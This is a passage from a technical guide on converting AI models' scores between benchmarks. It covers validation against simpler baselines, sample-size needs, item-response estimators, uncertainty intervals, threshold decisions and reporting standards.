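A method can do best on all these measures and still be the wrong conversion. Regression, for example, usually gives the smallest forecast error when the training set includes AI models with scores on both benchmarks, but it gives the wrong pass mark. To test a conversion between true scores, the analyst should turn it into forecasts with the earlier sampling algorithm. If the forecasts are too high for strong AI models and too low for weak ones, the benchmarks probably don't share one ability.

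### Which simpler methods to beat

A nonparametric conversion of true scores is worth its complexity only if it beats simpler methods:

- Mean-and-standard-deviation matching: if equipercentile linking does no better, the data are too few to show a curve, or the relationship is nearly straight.
- Equipercentile linking of observed scores: if it does as well as matching true scores, the correction for measurement error isn't helping.
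- The logistic fit of Ho and colleagues: it can use an AI model's scores on other benchmarks, so for a fair comparison the analyst should also run it with the test AI models' other scores hidden.

A forecast based only on covariates such as release date, without the score on A, is also a useful baseline. If the conversion barely improves on it, the score on A contributes little.

### Holding out whole developers and later generations

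Random test groups contain AI models with close relatives in the training set. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) shows how misleading this can be, using an example with 20 recordings from each of 30 people, in data resembling brain activity. A classifier reached 97% accuracy when it was tested on randomly chosen recordings. Accuracy was 26 points lower when each test used all the recordings from one person who had been left out of training. Both figures are correct, but only the lower one estimates accuracy for a new person.

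One way to test a benchmark conversion is to fit the method without any of one developer's AI models, convert those models' scores, and repeat this for each developer. Small developers can share a test group. The method should also be fitted separately to models released before a certain date and tested on later ones, since most users want to convert scores of new models.

Later AI models may score higher than every model in the training set, and matching ranks can't convert those scores. The analyst should report how often this happens, because a method can look accurate if the hard cases are left out. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's comparison, the most accurate regression methods left 14% to 40% of the hidden scores unpredicted.

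### What researchers have tested so far

No published test appears to compare a nonparametric true-score conversion between AI benchmarks with all three baselines on held-out AI models. The closest is BenchPress, for which Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted the scores of 27 AI models using only models released earlier. The median error was 9.2 points when they revealed one of the new model's scores, 4.8 when they revealed five and 2.6 when they revealed ten.

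The result for one revealed score is the most relevant to a conversion and the most trustworthy. Revealed scores count as errors of zero, which makes the other results look better than they are. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores in the table, so when ten are revealed, ten of its errors are zero and the median is the smallest of the other 11. Its reported error is 0.5 points, compared with 5.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has 79 scores.

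Removing all other AI models from the same developer did not significantly worsen the forecasts at the study's 1% threshold, although one of the two measures came close (p = 0.011). This is mildly reassuring, but the forecasts still used half of the AI model's own scores. Those scores may reveal its developer's typical strengths, which is information that a conversion from one score would lack.

The BenchPress 80% intervals contained about 80% of hidden scores, but they were wide. The typical interval was 32 points wide when the forecaster had five AI models' scores on the target benchmark and 23 points wide when it had 20, with similar coverage in both cases. The study ranked twelve forecasting methods by median error rather than log score. They did not include equipercentile linking or mean-and-standard-deviation matching, but one variant replaced scores with their ranks before fitting.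 Its error was almost the same as that of the logistic version (4.66 against 4.63 points).

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, fitted an S-shaped response curve to each of 148 benchmarks, then tested how well the resulting abilities ranked AI models on benchmarks they had left out of the fit together with any related ones. In their stricter comparison, the average rank correlation was 0.839, compared with 0.827 for averaging standardised scores and 0.849 for a method that used straight lines instead of curves. The curves therefore added little to the ranking. Rank correlations can't test whether converted scores are accurate, though, because they would be the same if every converted score were 10 points too high.

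The data for a proper test may already exist. The collection by Krsteski and colleagues has task-level results for 192 agents on SWE-bench Verified, 146 on Terminal-Bench, and 108 on each of two function-calling benchmarks. An analyst would first have to count how many agents each pair of benchmarks shares.

### How many AI models are needed

If a fraction q of the population has true scores below a given value, an estimate of q from n independent AI models has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). At the median, q is 0.5, so the standard error is 3.5 percentage points with 200 AI models and 7 with 50.

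These are errors in rank, and their effect on the converted score depends on how many AI models have scores close to it. The table uses the earlier example, in which true scores on both benchmarks follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.10. It assumes that the two benchmarks have separate samples and that each AI model's true score is known exactly. All errors are in percentage points.

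| True score | AI models per benchmark | Standard error of rank | Standard error of converted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 (median) | 50 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.60 (median) | 200 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.79 (97th percentile) | 50 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.79 (97th percentile) | 200 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Near the top, the rank is more precise but the converted score is less precise, because few AI models score high enough to show which scores correspond. With 50 AI models per benchmark, matching means and standard deviations would have a standard error of 3.3 points at 0.79, compared with 5.1 for matching ranks. Matching means and standard deviations may therefore do better on a small held-out test, even if its assumption that the two score distributions have the same shape is slightly wrong.

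Related versions of an AI model provide less evidence than the same number of independent models, and the earlier formula for questions that share a passage applies to them too. Suppose 200 AI models form 40 families of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within a family in whether a version falls below the score in question. They then provide as much evidence as 200/(1 + 4 × 0.8) ≈ 48 independent models. The 745 agents in Krsteski and colleagues' collection use only 343 AI models, so counting agents also overstates the independent evidence.

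Each shared AI model provides more information, but a handful is still too few. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined seven AI models with results on two versions of METR's time horizon, and six with scores on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro. A slope of 1 would mean that the newer test only shifts every result by the same amount on the chosen scale. With so few AI models, an analyst would have an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if it were about 25%. Detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 23 to 31 AI models. If the noise stays the same, doubling the spread of the models' scores cuts the required number to about a quarter.

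Beyond a certain point, training on more AI models barely reduces a conversion's error. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) predicted scores on four benchmarks from those on 13 or 14 others. The average error fell from 11–21 points with one training AI model to 4–10 points with the largest training sets. On the three benchmarks tested with both 64 and 128 training AI models, the larger set reduced the error by at most 0.3 points. The remaining error probably comes from special strengths and measurement error, which a larger training set doesn't remove.

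The test group also has to be large enough. With 50 independent test AI models, the measured coverage of an 80% interval has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the analyst could easily miss that the true coverage is only 70%.

### A simulation of four item-response estimators

Analysts with item-level results often fit a response curve to every item, and small samples cause particular trouble there. In July 2026, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested this in 18,000 simulated conditions. They took realistic item properties and ability distributions from six well-known benchmarks, generated answers under three common item-response models, and compared how well four estimation methods recovered rankings, predicted performance and item properties:

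- Marginal maximum likelihood averages over an assumed distribution of ability, usually a bell curve, to find the best-fitting item curves.
- Markov chain Monte Carlo draws many plausible values of every ability and item property.
- Variational inference replaces that slow sampling with a simpler approximation.
- A pseudo-Siamese neural network, from *Lost in Benchmarks?*, estimates abilities and item properties together.

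The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The methods that scaled to more items could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few AI models or when ability didn't follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common in AI evaluation. Jiang and colleagues conclude that trustworthy use depends on having enough AI models and running suitable diagnostics. For a conversion, the most useful diagnostic is to repeat their exercise on a small scale. The analyst simulates answers from the fitted curves for the actual number and mix of AI models, refits the curves, and checks whether they reproduce the known conversion.

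Estimates of item difficulty can be very stable when they are based on many AI models. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) fitted curves to two random groups of 500 open AI models and found a correlation of 0.992 between the two sets of item difficulties. But both groups probably contained versions of the same AI models, and the study used variational inference for both, so any error from that method would affect both sets.

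Errors from the fitting method can be large. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared variational inference with a method that looks for the single most probable set of parameter values. When the curves differed only in difficulty, the two methods' difficulty estimates correlated at 0.93 on average. When the curves could also differ in steepness, the steepness estimates correlated at only 0.13, because variational inference pushed them towards zero. A conversion between fitted curves depends on their steepness, so it is worth fitting them with both methods and comparing the converted scores.

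### Combining the sources of uncertainty

A converted score is uncertain because another sample of AI models would have given a different conversion, because the original score contains measurement error, and because the assumptions may be wrong. Resampling can combine the first two:

1. Draw developers or model families at random, with replacement, until the new sample has as many as the original. Keep all of a family's AI models together, and both scores of any AI model that took both benchmarks.
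2. Estimate the two true-score distributions and the conversion again from this sample.
3. Run the earlier sampling algorithm once with the new conversion, leaving out its last step if the interval is for a true score.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

*A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same principle to predict benchmark scores for untested AI models. It randomly draws values for both its fitted parameters and a model family's ability, so its prediction intervals reflect the uncertainty in both.

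Resampling can't show the effect of a wrong assumption, because every new sample shares it. For the assumption that both groups come from one population, the analyst can use the earlier rank offset. Applying the shift on a bell-curve scale avoids impossible ranks near the ends:

c_δ(t) = G⁻¹(Φ(Φ⁻¹(F(t)) + δ)),

where Φ turns a position on the standard bell curve into a rank. If the AI models that took the second benchmark are 0.3 standard deviations stronger than the others, δ = −0.3 corrects for it. In the example, values of δ from −0.3 to 0.3 move a converted score of 0.79 to anywhere between 0.76 and 0.82. A third benchmark that both groups took can indicate which values are plausible.

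Analysts should check other assumptions by refitting the model with a reasonable alternative, such as a wider measurement error or a different curve. In Costa's comparison of MMLU with MMLU-Pro, the slope was 0.98 with scores as log-odds and 1.31 with scores as percentages, so whether the newer test looks like a simple shift of the older one depends on the scale. The report should give the results of these checks as a range, because the data don't determine how probable each alternative is.

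### A threshold decision

Suppose a buyer requires 85% on the short benchmark, and an AI model has scored 80% on the long one. In the earlier example, the predicted true score on the short benchmark is 0.7908 with a standard deviation of 0.0215, so the chance that the true score exceeds 0.85 is about 0.3%. A run on 30 items adds measurement error with a standard deviation of 0.089, which raises the total standard deviation to 0.092. The chance that the observed score exceeds 0.85 is about 26%.

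Those figures treat the conversion as known exactly. Adding the sampling errors from the earlier table changes them very unevenly:

| Conversion | Chance that the true score exceeds 0.85 | Chance that a 30-item score exceeds 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 0.3% | 26% |
| Estimated from 200 AI models per benchmark | 4% | 27% |
| Estimated from 50 AI models per benchmark | 14% | 29% |

Measurement error dominates the last column, so a better conversion would hardly change it. A buyer who ignored sampling error would be far too confident about the true score. The population assumption matters even more than sampling error. With 200 AI models per benchmark, shifts of δ between −0.3 and 0.3 move the 4% chance to between 0.4% and 19%. The chance would reach 50% only if the AI models that took the short benchmark were about 0.6 standard deviations weaker than the others.

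The buyer must also decide which column applies. This AI model very probably fails if the requirement concerns performance on all questions of this kind, but it has roughly a one-in-four chance of passing by luck if the requirement is judged on a single 30-item run. If the true score were 0.79, a developer allowed three attempts, each on a fresh set of items, would pass at least once about 58% of the time.

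The chance of adequacy a buyer should require depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If accepting an inadequate AI model is nine times as bad as rejecting an adequate one, the buyer should accept a model only when its chance of being adequate exceeds 90%.

### Using converted scores in later analysis

Researchers often use capability estimates in further calculations. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, tests several hypotheses using gaps on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It repeated the analysis with another index for the 55% of its 18,574 papers that the second index covered, and two main results kept the same direction. This tests whether the results depend on the choice of index, but it doesn't account for the uncertainty in each index value.

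Suppose an analyst converts scores from a 30-item benchmark and then estimates how the converted true scores rise with training compute. Treating the best prediction for each AI model as a measurement understates the scatter in true scores. If the true scores of AI models with the same compute have a standard deviation of 0.07, their best predictions have a standard deviation of only about 0.043, and the standard error of the slope would be about 62% too small. Using a single random draw for each AI model restores the right scatter, but the standard error is still 38% too small because it ignores how much the slope would vary between sets of draws.

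The solution is to create several complete datasets, such as 20, each with a new draw for every AI model. The analyst runs the regression on each dataset and averages the slopes. The variance of the average is

W + (1 + 1/M)B,

where W is the average squared standard error, B is the variance of the slopes between datasets, and M is the number of datasets.

The draws must account for the other variables in the regression. If the analyst draws true scores without using compute, each draw is pulled towards the average of all AI models, and the slope shrinks to about 56% of its correct value in this example. When the converted score is the explanatory variable, the draws must use the outcome for the same reason.

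Each dataset should also use a single resampled conversion for all its AI models. An error in the conversion shifts all their scores together, so drawing a new conversion for each model would wrongly average these errors out.

### What to report

A report of a conversion should state:

- whether it converts true scores, forecasts an observed score or equalises pass rates, and which repetitions define the true score
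- the versions of both benchmarks, with the prompts, scaffolds, reasoning settings and graders
- the population of AI models, their release dates, and the number of AI models and developers on each benchmark and on both
- the method, the assumed size of the measurement error, and how the analyst chose any penalty
- the range of scores that the data support
- the held-out errors, log scores and interval coverage, with the baselines, for random cases, whole developers and later generations
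- the combined uncertainty from sampling and measurement, and separately the range of answers under other plausible assumptions

Random draws of the conversion should accompany the table of converted scores, so that other researchers can carry the uncertainty into their own work.

For the example with 200 AI models per benchmark, the report could state the main result like this: An observed score of 80% on the long benchmark corresponds to an expected true score of 79% on the short one, with a 95% interval from 73% to 86%. A single 30-item run would probably give a score between 60% and 98%. If the AI models that took the two benchmarks differ in average ability by up to 0.3 standard deviations, the expected true score could be from 76% to 82%.
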